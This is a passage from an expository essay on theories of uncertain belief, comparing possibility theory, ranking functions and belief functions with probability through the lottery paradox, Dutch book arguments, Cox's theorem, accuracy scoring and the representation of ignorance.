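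They base subjective possibility on Smets's transferable belief model, in which a person bets by dividing the mass of each focal set equally among its members. Many belief functions can lead to the same bets. The least informative of these has nested focal sets, so it corresponds to a possibility measure. Baaj and Marquis (2026), in *Probabilistic Classification from Possibilistic Data*, give the formula for going from the betting probabilities p back to the possibilities:

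π(i) = the sum, over all outcomes j, of the smaller of p(i) and p(j)

For a late train this is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8, because the 0.5 for arriving on time counts only as 0.3. The two translations give different results:

| Outcome | Probability | Most informative possibility | Possibility from bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Late | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Early | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

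The possibilities in the last column correspond to masses of 0.2 on {on time}, 0.2 on {on time, late} and 0.6 on all three outcomes. Dividing each mass equally among the outcomes in its set gives back 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Neither column lists probabilities. In a ten-outcome example from Baaj and Marquis, the formula turns a probability of 0.05 into a possibility of 0.50. The limits can also be far apart. The probability that the train is on time or early is 0.7, but in the "most informative" column this claim has a necessity of 0.5 and a possibility of 1.

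Both translations give heads and tails each a possibility of 1 if the coin is fair. When a person knows nothing about Schilcher, possibility theory also gives 1 to "Schilcher is a white wine" and to its denial, so it represents the fair coin and the unknown wine the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly calls the theory's distinctions very coarse in situations that involve chance. Belief functions can represent the two cases differently because their focal sets need not be nested.

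### Ranks of disbelief

A ranking function κ gives every world a whole number from 0 upwards, or infinity. A rank of 0 means that the person does not disbelieve that this is the actual world, and higher ranks mean firmer disbelief. At least one world must have rank 0. The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank of any world in it, and the empty set has rank infinity, so

κ(A or B) = min(κ(A), κ(B))

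A person believes A if κ(not-A) > 0, and the strength of the belief is the rank of not-A. The person disbelieves A if κ(A) > 0, and suspends judgement if A and not-A both have rank 0. A and not-A cannot both have positive ranks, since one of them contains a world of rank 0.

Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, in *Ranking Theory*, use an example about someone who has heard the name Tweetie and does not know who or what Tweetie is. The person assigns ranks to eight worlds:

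| | Bird, not a penguin | Bird and penguin | Neither bird nor penguin | Penguin but not a bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can fly | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Cannot fly | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

"Tweetie is a bird" and its denial both have rank 0, so the person has no opinion on whether Tweetie is a bird. "Tweetie is a penguin" has rank 1, the lowest number in the two penguin columns, so the person believes with strength 1 that Tweetie is not a penguin. The person also believes that Tweetie is not a flightless bird, because the two worlds where Tweetie is one have ranks 2 and 1.

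Huber's *Ranking Theory* defines the rank of a disbelieved claim as the smallest number of independent, minimally reliable sources that would have to assert it before the person stopped disbelieving it. The unit is arbitrary, so doubling every rank leaves the person's state unchanged. This makes ranks hard to compare between people, since one person's disbelief at rank 2 may be as firm as another's at rank 4. Kern-Isberner and colleagues liken the difficulty to that of comparing how much two people want something.

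Because ranks come in grades, a ranking function can represent one belief as firmer than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Roorda, who argued against equating belief with probability 1. People may believe that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth US president and be more confident that he either was a president or was not. If both beliefs had probability 1, they would be equally strong, and a believer should risk a million dollars to win one dollar by betting that Fillmore was the thirteenth. A ranking function can give the denials of these claims ranks of, say, 3 and infinity, so that the person believes both claims but holds the second more firmly.

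Ranks translate into possibilities by the formula

π(w) = 2^(−κ(w))

The formula 2^(−rank) converts ranks 0, 1, 2 and infinity into possibilities 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 0. Any other base above 1 would also work. Since a lower rank means a higher possibility, the min rule for ranks becomes the max rule for possibilities, and a person believes A exactly when N(A) > 0. Kern-Isberner and colleagues call the two theories equivalent. This is true of the structure described so far, provided ranks need not be whole numbers, since a possibility of 0.7 corresponds to a rank of about 0.51. The theories differ more in interpretation. The rules for learning also separate ranks from the purely qualitative reading of possibility, because ranking theory subtracts ranks, and subtraction requires more than an order.

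Goldszmidt and Pearl treated ranks as orders of magnitude of probability, so that a proposition of rank k has a probability of roughly ε^k, where ε is a tiny number. If ε is 0.001, rank 1 means about one in a thousand and rank 2 about one in a million. If A and B have these ranks and are mutually exclusive, the probability of "A or B" is about 0.001 + 0.000001 = 0.001001. This is still about one in a thousand, so "A or B" has rank 1, the lower of the two ranks. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding ranks, and dividing them to subtracting ranks.

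The approximation works only if the number of alternatives is small compared with 1/ε. A thousand exclusive alternatives, each with probability 0.001, have a total probability of 1, which corresponds to rank 0, but the min rule gives them rank 1. The approximation becomes exact if ε shrinks towards 0 while the frame stays the same, but the chances of actual tickets and machine parts do not shrink.

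### Believing everything one's beliefs imply

The main attraction of ranks is that a person's beliefs are always consistent and include everything that follows from them. Suppose someone believes A and believes B, so that κ(not-A) and κ(not-B) are both above 0. The denial of "A and B" is "not-A or not-B", and its rank is the lower of those two ranks. That rank is also above 0, so the person believes "A and B" as well. The beliefs are consistent because they are all true in the worlds of rank 0, and there is always at least one such world.

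Beliefs remain consistent and closed under conjunction if we set a higher standard for belief. For example, we could say that a person believes A only if κ(not-A) is above 3, and count anything weaker as suspended judgement. Kern-Isberner and colleagues add that the axioms of ranking theory are equivalent to this guarantee for every threshold. The min rule is necessary because without it, A and B could each have strength 3 while "A and B" had only strength 1, and a person with a threshold of 2 would then believe both claims but not their conjunction.

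A probability threshold gives no such guarantee. If two independent claims each have probability 0.99, their conjunction has probability 0.9801, so each claim meets a threshold of 0.99 but the conjunction does not.

### A lottery with 1,000 tickets

Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and someone believes every claim with a probability of at least 0.99. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so they believe of each ticket that it will lose. They also believe that one ticket will win, so, as in the lottery with 100 tickets, their beliefs cannot all be true. They believe that tickets 1 to 10 will all lose, which has probability 0.99, but not that tickets 1 to 11 will all lose, which has probability 0.989.

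The philosopher Henry Kyburg, who introduced the lottery paradox, concluded that rational people need not believe the conjunction of everything they believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many others blame the threshold instead. Some, including John Pollock, Sharon Ryan and Igor Douven, keep the threshold but make exceptions for cases like lotteries. Hannes Leitgeb lets the threshold depend on the context. In this lottery, any threshold above 0.999 restores consistency, but then the person no longer believes that any particular ticket will lose.

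Ranking theory leads to the same result. The frame has 1,000 worlds, one for each ticket that could win. Nothing distinguishes the tickets, so all the worlds should have the same rank, which must be 0 because at least one world must have rank 0. "Ticket 1 will win" therefore has rank 0, so the person does not believe that ticket 1 will lose. Raising the threshold for belief does not change this, and the threshold cannot be lowered.

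The person could avoid this in two ways, but neither is attractive. They could give rank 0 to ticket 1 and rank 1 to the rest, and so believe, for no reason, that ticket 1 will win. Or they could add a world in which the draw has no winner, and give that world rank 0 and each ticket rank 1. They would then believe of every ticket that it will lose, but also that nobody will win.

So the person's beliefs are consistent because they believe very little. They suspend judgement on whether ticket 1 will win, and also on whether the winner will be among tickets 1 to 999, because "ticket 1,000 will win" also has rank 0. Someone who holds 999 tickets is clearly in a better position than someone who holds one, but ranks alone don't distinguish them, so a ranking theorist has to bring in probabilities to explain the difference.

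This may seem acceptable for lotteries, since people who buy tickets often say they might win. This reply fits Gilbert Harman's suggestion, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the ticket holder does not believe the ticket will lose but fully believes it is objectively unlikely to win.

The reply is less convincing for ordinary beliefs with the same structure. Suppose a warehouse holds 1,000 identical-looking light bulbs, exactly one of them faulty, and we take one home. Most people would surely say they believe it works. If the frame contains only "our bulb works" and "our bulb is faulty", a ranking function can give the second rank 1, and we believe that the bulb works. If the frame instead lists every bulb that could be the faulty one and we rank these possibilities equally, we lose this belief, although we have learned nothing new about our bulb. Whether we believe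 something can therefore depend on how finely we describe the possibilities, just as the probabilities given by the principle of indifference change when we divide yellow into lemon and amber.

### A machine with 1,000 parts

In the lottery, a person who uses ranks believes too little, but in other cases they may believe too much. Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts, each of which fails with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 0.99996. Now suppose we instead give each part's failure a possibility of 0.01. "Some part fails" means "part 1 fails or part 2 fails or …", so by the max rule its possibility is the largest of the individual possibilities, which is 0.01.

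| Number of parts | Probability of at least one failure | Possibility of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.99996 | 0.01 |

With 69 parts, a failure is more likely than not, but the necessity that every part works is still 0.99. Ranks behave similarly. If the failure of each part has rank 1, then the claim that some part fails also has rank 1, so we believe that all 1,000 parts work as firmly as we believe that any one part works.

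The same property makes beliefs closed under conjunction. A person who believes that each part of a machine works, and believes what follows from this, must believe that the whole machine works. Small doubts cannot add up to a large one, because if they did, the person could believe each of several claims but not their conjunction. Likewise, an author who believes every sentence in a long book must believe that the book has no mistakes, yet few experienced authors would believe that.

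Sometimes doubts should not add up. Suppose all 1,000 parts come from one batch of steel, which has probability 0.01 of being bad. If the steel is bad, every part fails; otherwise none do. The probability that at least one part fails is then also 0.01. This probability can never be lower than the probability that a particular part fails, so the max rule gives the smallest value consistent with the individual failure probabilities. The rule is correct if all the doubts have one cause and much too optimistic if the causes are independent, but we cannot tell from the rule which case we are in.

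A defender of the quantitative reading can reply that the table misuses the theory. If possibility is an upper limit on probability, "some part fails" needs a possibility of at least 0.99996. By the max rule, at least one part's failure must have a possibility that high, and since the parts are alike, every part's failure must. This removes the false reassurance, but it also discards most of what we know about a single part, whose failure has probability 0.01 but is assigned possibility 0.99996.

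Ranking theory can also represent the sensible opinion about the machine. If we give rank 1 to the world in which no part fails, and rank 0 to every world with between 1 and 30 failures, then we believe that some part will fail and suspend judgement about each part. But we could choose these ranks only because we had already worked out that about ten failures were likely. An engineer who wants to work out the reliability of the machine from the reliability of its parts needs that calculation, and neither max nor min can do it. Spohn can accept this, since he means ranks to be used alongside probabilities.

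### Do people follow the max rule?

If possibility described people's judgements well and probability described them badly, that would be a reason to record expert opinion as possibilities, even though the machine shows that they are sometimes a bad guide. A few experiments address this, several of them with radiologists. In *Empirical Evaluation of Possibility Theory in Human Radiological Diagnosis* (1998), four experienced radiologists looked at 24 films, made diagnoses and said how confident they were. They reported the same confidence whether they expressed it as a subjective probability or in possibilistic form. This is weak evidence because there were only four participants, and equal answers do not favour either theory.

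In *Testing the descriptive validity of possibility theory in human judgments of uncertainty*, Raufaste, da Silva Neves and Mariné (2003) reported a later series of four experiments that tested the rules more directly. In the first two, they examined whether basic possibilistic measures describe people's judgements. They then introduced a new measuring instrument, the Ψ-scale, to compare the possibilistic and probabilistic rules for "A or B" and "A and B". They concluded that human judgement is essentially qualitative and closer to possibility theory than to probability theory. They also described a qualitative rule of thumb that expert radiologists used for conjunctions.

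Judgments can be closer to possibility than to probability without following the max rule. *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates, 1989) reports two studies in which people very often judged "A or B" to be less likely than one of its parts. This violates both the max rule and the laws of probability, which make "A or B" at least as likely as each part. The participants had not simply taken "A or B" to mean "A or B, but not both". Their answers looked more like averages of the likelihoods of A and B.

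If someone gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, and the two exclude each other, then "A or B" gets 1 by adding, 0.8 by the max rule and 0.5 by averaging. Showing only that people's judgements fall below the sum therefore does not distinguish the max rule from averaging. A judgement below 0.8 counts against the max rule, and Carlson and Yates found many judgements of this kind.

There is even less evidence on ranks. Kern-Isberner and colleagues know of no experiment that directly tests ranking theory by asking people how strongly they disbelieve things. Two obstacles are that people would have to express a belief as disbelief in its denial, and that the scale has no natural middle. People can treat a probability of 0.5 as moderate, but on a scale from 0 to infinity it is unclear whether a rank of 5 is high or low. Kern-Isberner and colleagues do cite Juslin and colleagues (2011), who found that people neglected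 background frequencies less in a task that used logarithms, which let them add instead of multiply. Ranks also add where probabilities multiply, but so do the logarithms of ordinary probabilities, so this result supports a format for probabilities at least as much as it supports ranks.

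## Whether degrees of belief must add up

Experiments of this kind show how people judge, but people whose judgements do not add up may be making a mistake. Three well-known arguments are meant to show that they are: one about bets, one about what any numerical measure of belief must be like, and one about accuracy. The main opposing argument is that additive degrees of belief cannot represent ignorance.

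### A sure loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for one side whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used the idea to defend additivity, and Huber sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. A person's degree of belief in A is the price at which they would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise.
2. It is a defect to accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss.
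3. People whose prices break the laws of probability will accept such a set, and people whose prices obey them will not. This is a theorem.
4. So degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, including additivity.

Ellsberg's urn shows how the loss arises. Its belief function gives 0 to black, 0 to yellow and 2/3 to "black or yellow". If someone both buys and sells bets using these numbers as prices, a bookmaker can buy bets on black and on yellow from that person for nothing, and sell the person a bet on "black or yellow" for 2/3. The table shows the person's gains and losses.

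| Ball drawn | Sold black for 0 | Sold yellow for 0 | Bought "black or yellow" for 2/3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Black | −1 | 0 | +1/3 | −2/3 |
| Yellow | 0 | −1 | +1/3 | −2/3 |

The loss is the amount by which the price of "black or yellow" exceeds the sum of the prices of "black" and "yellow". If the price of "black or yellow" were lower than that sum, the bookmaker would make the opposite trades. This happens with possibilities. If heads and tails each have possibility 1, someone who uses these values as prices pays 2 for the two bets and gets back 1. Ranks run from 0 to infinity, so nobody can use them as prices without converting them first.

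Huber thinks the weak point is the link between belief and betting. Someone may happily bet 5.2 euros to 4.8 that tomorrow will be sunny but refuse to bet 520,000 to 480,000, without being any less confident of sunshine. Someone who badly wants to be married by the end of the week may pay more for a bet on it than their confidence warrants. Betting prices are therefore an imperfect measure of belief, and a person can set faulty prices without having faulty beliefs.

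Shafer objects more specifically that nobody has to buy and sell a bet at the same price. In the seventeenth century people used a single price because it was fair, partly because both sides could expect to break even in the long run. De Finetti replaced the fair price with a personal one but still required it to be the same for buying and selling, and Shafer has never found a justification for this. He sees nothing incoherent in asking more for a bet than one would pay for it, refusing to bet at all, or betting only against people who are no better informed.

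The urn example supports him. The person in the table loses because they give away bets on black, which nobody would do knowing that up to 60 of the 90 balls may be black.

### Separate prices for buying and selling

Let b(A) be the most a person will pay for a bet on A, and s(A) the least they will accept for selling one. Someone who sells a bet on A for s receives s and pays out 1 if A is true. This leaves them exactly where they would be if they had bought a bet on not-A for 1 − s. So

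s(A) = 1 − b(not-A)

Plausibility and belief are related in the same way. In the urn example, the person will pay nothing for a bet on black but will not sell one for less than 2/3. The bookmaker now has to pay 2/3 for each of the bets on black and yellow, so the person no longer faces a sure loss.

Kerkvliet and Meester (2017), in *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*, work out what remains of the Dutch book argument. They assume that a person accepts any bet that is certain to win, ignores the size of the stakes, and accepts two bets together if they would accept each alone. These conditions are enough to rule out a sure loss. They do not imply additivity, but only two inequalities. If A and B exclude each other, a bet on each amounts to a bet on "A or B", so

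b(A or B) ≥ b(A) + b(B)

s(A or B) ≤ s(A) + s(B)

If the buying and selling prices are always equal, the two inequalities make the prices additive. If they differ, the buying prices are the lower probabilities of some family of probabilities. Additivity therefore comes from using a single price for buying and selling, which the wish to avoid losing money does not by itself require.

This defends lower probabilities in general, which is more than a supporter of belief functions wants. Suppose a machine prints a number from 1 to 4. We know that it either prints all four equally often or prints only 1 and 2, equally often, but we do not know which. A cautious bettor pays the smaller of the two probabilities:

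| Bet | Probability if all four numbers occur | Probability if only 1 and 2 occur | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 or 4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 or 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 or 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

These prices, from an example by Kerkvliet and Meester, cannot lead to a sure loss, but they are not the values of a belief function. For a belief function, the belief in "2, 3 or 4" plus the belief in "2" must be at least the belief in "2 or 3" plus the belief in "2 or 4". Here the first sum is 3/4 and the second is 1.

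Kerkvliet and Meester therefore add a condition that compares two lists of bets by adding up the amount each bet on its own is guaranteed to pay. If the first list's total is at least as high as the second's, whatever a person might come to know, the person should pay at least as much in total for the first list. They prove that the buying prices that meet this and the earlier conditions are exactly the belief functions. Their 2015 paper motivates this approach with the example of someone who has no idea which of two possibilities is true. This person may pay nothing for a bet on either, but would pay 1 for a bet on "one or the other", because only that bet guarantees a payment.

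The condition seems reasonable for that person, but much less so for the person with the machine, who knows that "2 or 3" and "2 or 4" each have probability exactly 1/2. So 1/2 is a sensible price for each bet. To meet the extra condition, they would have to pay less for these bets or more for the others, and the danger of losing money gives them no reason to do either.

### Bets that pay only on what comes to light

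The decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray kept the single price but changed when the bets pay. Petturiti and Vantaggi (2021), in *How to assess coherent beliefs*, build on his idea that we may never find out exactly what happened. For example, a clause in a contract may take effect before anyone knows whether some event has occurred. In Jaffray's scheme, a bet on A pays 1 if the information we receive entails A, and nothing otherwise.

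Suppose a referee draws the ball from Ellsberg's urn in private and reports only whether it is red. A bet on black never pays, because no report entails that the ball is black, so 0 is a fair price for buying or selling it. A bet on "black or yellow" pays whenever the referee says "not red", and 2/3 is a fair price. The bookmaker's trades no longer guarantee a loss, because after a report of "not red" the person receives 1 from the bet on "black or yellow", owes nothing on the separate bets on black and on yellow, and gains 1/3 overall.

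Petturiti and Vantaggi prove that prices in this scheme are safe from a Dutch book exactly when they agree with some belief function. If the possible pieces of information are nested, that function is a necessity measure. The logician Jeff Paris extended the Dutch book method to other non-standard notions of truth in 2001.

This is a stronger result for belief functions than the one about buying prices, because it assumes, as de Finetti did, a single price for each bet. But some of the prices still add up. "The information will be exactly {red}" and "the information will be exactly {black, yellow}" exclude each other, and the prices of bets on them, which are the masses, are additive. A Bayesian can accept the whole theorem and, much like Pearl, treat Bel(A) as an ordinary probability, in this case the probability that A will be established.

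### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the laws of probability without mentioning bets or frequencies. In outline, his assumptions are:

- The degree of belief in a claim, given some information, is a single real number.
- The degree of not-A depends only on the degree of A.
- The degree of "A and B" depends only on the degree of A and the degree of B given A.
- These dependences are smooth, and a higher degree for either part means a higher degree for "A and B".

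The conclusion is that the degrees are probabilities, possibly on another scale, as percentages are. The proof starts from the fact that there are two ways to build up "A and B and C". We can combine A with B and then add C, or combine B with C and then add A. If F is the function that gives the degree of a conjunction, both routes must lead to the same number:

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

Cox showed that a smooth function with this property is multiplication on a suitable scale. The rule for denials then becomes 1 − x after a further change of scale, and additivity follows. If A and B exclude each other, B entails not-A, so

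P(not-A and not-B) = P(not-A) × (1 − P(B | not-A)) = P(not-A) − P(B) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

"A or B" is the denial of "not-A and not-B", so its probability is P(A) + P(B).

Supporters of belief functions reject the assumptions that a single number describes a person's attitude to a claim and that this number determines their degree of belief in its denial. In the urn, "red" and "red or black" both have belief 1/3, but "not red" has belief 2/3 and "neither red nor black" has belief 0, so belief in a claim does not determine belief in its denial. Possibility theorists reject the same assumptions, since "Tuesday" and "before Friday" are both fully possible for Anna's parcel, while their denials have possibilities of 1 and 0.2. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, observes that the two assumptions must be accepted or rejected together, because a person whose degrees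 for A and not-A can vary separately needs two numbers to describe their attitude to A.

Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz (1986), in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, think that belief functions depart from probability mainly by dropping another assumption, that we can assign a degree of belief to every well-defined claim. This doesn't seem quite right, because a belief function does give every claim a number, though the number may be 0 for both a claim and its denial.

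With ranking functions, by contrast, a single number, the rank of not-A minus the rank of A, is enough. It is positive for belief, negative for disbelief and 0 for suspended judgement, and the number for not-A is the same with the opposite sign. But ranking functions violate the assumption that more confidence in one part always means more confidence in the whole. If someone believes A with strength 2, and believes B given A with strength 5, they believe "A and B" with strength 2, and raising the 5 to 6 makes no difference. A ranking theorist therefore has to defend the view that a conjunction is only as firm as its weakest part, which is hard to do in the case of the machine with 1,000 parts.

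Van Horn defends using a single number for each degree of belief mainly as the simplest option, and adds that simplicity counts only if the resulting theory is satisfactory. This defence is sensible, but it means the theorem cannot refute someone who already finds a single number unsatisfactory.

### A counterexample with twelve worlds

The proof also has a gap. Halpern (2011, first published in 1999) exposes it in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, using a frame of twelve worlds in four groups of three. Each world has a weight, and degrees of belief are ratios of weights, with one small change. The figures below omit the powers of ten by which Halpern scales the groups.

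| Weights in the group | First world, given the first two | First two worlds, given all three | First world, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, F must turn the two middle numbers into the last one. The change is in the bottom row, where the last number would be 3/19 if Halpern had not subtracted a tiny amount, δ, from the weight of 3 whenever all three worlds in the group are still possible. Now combine 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19:

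1. Combining 3/5 with 5/11 gives 3/11, and combining that with 11/19 gives 3/19.
2. Combining 5/11 with 11/19 gives 5/19, and combining 3/5 with that gives (3 − δ)/19.

The two calculations give different answers, so F lacks the property that Cox's proof relies on, and no change of scale turns these degrees into probabilities. The degrees still satisfy Cox's rules for denials and conjunctions, with a smooth F. This is possible because the frame contains no chain of propositions to which these three numbers apply in succession, so the two calculations never have to agree.

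Halpern's counterexample weakens the proof more than it supports the rival theories, because his degrees of belief are additive given any fixed piece of information. The problem lies only in how the degrees given different pieces of information relate to each other. An earlier example by Dubois and Prade is closer to the rival theories. It uses the minimum for conjunctions and 1 − x for negations, and only a requirement that the conjunction rule be smooth or strictly increasing excludes it.

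In his follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern corrects his account of what Cox had assumed and credits Jeff Paris with a rigorous version of the theorem. Paris assumes a frame so rich that any three degrees of belief occur in succession, at least approximately, along some chain of propositions. This requires infinitely many worlds. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) points out that this is awkward for the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who made the theorem a foundation of his work and insisted on using only finite sets.

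One can also keep each frame finite and require the same rules to work in every frame, or enlarge a frame with irrelevant events such as coin tosses. Van Horn argues for a requirement of this sort because a general logic of uncertainty should handle three unrelated claims, whatever the degree of belief in each. Halpern considers all the repairs strong and arguably unnatural, partly because they rule out anyone who distinguishes only finitely many grades of belief. Van Horn's argument seems good to me for a general logic, but someone who sorts risks into five grades isn't trying to build one.

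Similar derivations can also support alternatives to probability. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) takes axioms that others had used to justify a Bayesian updating rule, restates them for possibilities in a form that assumes the max rule, and derives a rule for updating possibilities.

### The accuracy argument

The philosopher James Joyce put forward a defence of probability in 1998 that does not depend on betting:

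1. A degree of belief in a true claim is more accurate the closer it is to 1, and a degree of belief in a false claim is more accurate the closer it is to 0.
2. It is a defect to have degrees of belief if some alternative would be more accurate in every possible world.
3. Given certain conditions on how to measure distance, degrees that break the laws of probability always have such an alternative, and degrees that obey them never do. This is a theorem.
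4. So degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between degrees of belief and truth values (1 for true, 0 for false). Betty's report that a tree has fallen on Shafer's car gives belief 0.9 to "the tree fell" and 0 to its denial. If the tree fell, the score is (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0)² = 0.01. If it did not, the score is 0.9² + 1² = 1.81. Adding 0.05 to each degree makes them sum to 1 and lowers the scores to 0.005 and 1.805, so the additive degrees are more accurate either way. The improvement is larger for complete ignorance, where degrees of 0 and 0 score 1 whatever happens, while 1/2 and 1/2 score 1/2.

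Huber reports an objection by Aaron Bronfman. Joyce's conditions allow many measures of inaccuracy, and the additive degrees a person should move to can depend on which measure is used. A move justified by one measure may, in some world, leave the person less accurate by another, so it is unclear why they should move at all. The objection has little force against someone who has settled on the Brier score, but that person needs a reason for choosing it.

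The statistician Dennis Lindley had already used scores to argue against the alternatives to probability in 1982. Suppose a person gives each claim a number and receives a penalty that depends on the number and on whether the claim is true, and the penalties are added together. Lindley argued that, under fairly weak conditions on the penalties, if the numbers are not probabilities or transformations of probabilities, some other set of numbers would receive a lower total penalty whichever claims are true, and he concluded that probability was inevitable.

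I. R. Goodman, Hung Nguyen and Gerald Rogers argued in 1991 that the words "or transformations" allow some degrees of belief that don't add up. Suppose the penalty for stating x is (√x − 1)² if the claim is true and x if it is false. Someone who thinks the claim has probability p then minimizes their expected penalty by stating p². For a fair coin, they state 1/4 for heads, 1/4 for tails and 1 for "heads or tails". These numbers form a belief function, with mass 1/4 on each side of the coin and 1/2 on the pair. The square of any probability function is also a belief function, because P(A)² is the chance that two independent draws both land in A.

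This reply does not work for the urn's belief function, which gives "red" and "red or black" the same value. If that function were a one-to-one transformation of some probability function, black would have probability 0, and so would yellow, by the same argument. "Black or yellow" would then also have probability 0, and so the same belief as the impossible proposition, but its belief is 2/3 and that of the impossible proposition is 0.

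### What should a degree of belief be close to?

A more basic reply is that the accuracy argument is circular. Joyce and Lindley score a degree of belief as an estimate of truth, with a target of 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The targets for A and not-A then always sum to 1, so we should expect the best estimates to do the same. If Bel(A) instead measures how far the evidence establishes A, the target should arguably be 1 if the evidence establishes A and 0 otherwise. The targets for A and not-A are then both 0 when the evidence establishes neither.

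Petturiti and Vantaggi make this change with the Brier score. Betty's case then has a third possible outcome, in which nobody ever finds out about the tree.

| What comes to light | Score for 0.9 and 0 | Score for 0.95 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| The tree fell | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| The tree did not fall | 1.81 | 1.805 |
| Neither | 0.81 | 0.905 |

The additive degrees still do better in the first two rows but worse in the last, so they no longer do better in every case. In general, degrees of belief can be beaten in every case if and only if they agree with no belief function.

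We can picture the proof by plotting the degrees of belief in A and not-A as a point. The ordinary targets are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the degrees sum to 1 on the line between them. For any point off that line, the nearest point on it is closer to both targets. Adding the target (0, 0) turns the line into a triangle, in which the degrees sum to at most 1. The philosopher J. R. G. Williams has generalised the accuracy argument in this way to non-classical truth values. Which degrees of belief the argument supports depends on which truth values are possible.

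So accuracy does not settle the dispute, but it does clarify what each side is committed to. Joyce's target is the right one for someone deciding whether to call a tow truck, who is in a position like that of Pearl's engineer with the broken circuit. The other target is more useful to a lawyer who has to prove that the tree fell.

### Is there life near Sirius?

The main argument against additivity is that a person's ignorance should survive a redescription of the alternatives. Shafer's example, which Van Horn quotes, is whether there are living beings in orbit around the star Sirius. Most of us have no idea. If the alternatives are "life" and "no life", the principle of indifference gives life a probability of 1/2. But we could also ask whether Sirius has planets, and then there are three alternatives: life, planets without life, and no planets. Life now has a probability of 1/3. One can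 push the number up as easily as down:

| Alternatives | Probability of life |
|---|---|
| Life; no life | 1/2 |
| Life; planets but no life; no planets | 1/3 |
| Only microbes; some larger organisms; no life | 2/3 |

As an argument, it runs as follows:

1. A person who knows nothing about a question should have the same degree of belief in an answer however finely they list the alternatives.
2. Probability can represent ignorance only by treating the listed alternatives as equally likely.
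3. The probability of life then depends on the list.
4. So probability cannot represent ignorance.

The vacuous belief function gives "life" a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 with all three lists. Possibility theory gives every alternative a possibility of 1, and ranking theory gives every alternative a rank of 0, so they pass this test too.

Van Horn gives two Bayesian replies. One is that nobody is ever completely ignorant, although he admits that complete ignorance is still useful as a limiting case. The other, which he thinks comes from Jaynes, is that different lists express different information. The list with three alternatives omits life without planets, so anyone who uses it must know that life needs planets. This second reply has some merit, because if we include life without planets, two of the four alternatives include life, and the probability of life is 1/2 again. Conditioning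 on the fact that life needs planets then eliminates one of those two and lowers the probability to 1/3.

But most people who answer 1/2 to the simple question already know that life needs planets, even if they didn't think to mention it. And the list with microbes requires no astronomical knowledge, since any life near Sirius either includes larger organisms or does not. It is hard to see what new information could justify raising the probability of life from 1/2 to 2/3.

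A Bayesian can instead give up the principle of indifference. The axioms allow a person to give life a probability of 1/2, or 1/10, and keep it there whichever list of alternatives they use. The contradiction arises only if they treat the alternatives on every list as equally likely, and that premise is doubtful. It is then hard to say why the probability should be 1/2 rather than 1/10. Jaynes proposed that if a change to the problem leaves the person's information the same, the probabilities should stay the same too. Van Horn concedes that this sometimes gives several answers and sometimes none, and that Bayesians have too many techniques for representing ignorance to agree on one. He also thinks the rapid spread of Bayesian methods in science suggests that the problem need not be serious in practice.

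Kerkvliet and Meester (2015), in *Assessing forensic evidence by computing belief functions*, argue that requiring degrees of belief to add up can cause serious problems in court. In a Dutch case, a car with two people in it caused an accident, and nobody could tell which of them had been driving. The standard approach gives each a probability of 1/2. Kerkvliet and Meester object that this is already a statement about each individual, whereas the evidence concerns only the pair. They would assign a belief of 0 to each person having driven and a belief of 1 to one of the two having driven. Critics have replied that a court has to decide, so a belief of 0 in both guilt and innocence is useless to it. Kerkvliet and Meester answer that a court should convict only if the belief in guilt is high enough, and here it is not. That is a good answer, but a probability of 1/2 is also too low to convict,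 so the choice between the two starting points matters only when there is further evidence to combine with them.

A rival solution is to use a family of probability functions. If we know nothing about Sirius, we can use the family of all probability functions, which gives life a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 for every list in the table. *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions*, a reply to Shafer, calls this interval from 0 to 1 the proper representation of ignorance. Every function in the family is additive, so someone can accept everything Shafer says about ignorance and still hold that each probability function they consider should be additive.

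Shafer's doubts about families in Betty's case apply here too, since there is no obvious frequency for life near one particular star. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed treating the members of a family as degrees of belief among which a person is undecided, but Shafer objects that this does not explain how to get from evidence to a family. If only the betting prices matter, we still need to know what evidence they are based on. The Sirius example does not help to answer these fair questions, since the vacuous belief function and the family of all probabilities give exactly the same bounds.

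## Learning a fact: conditioning a belief function

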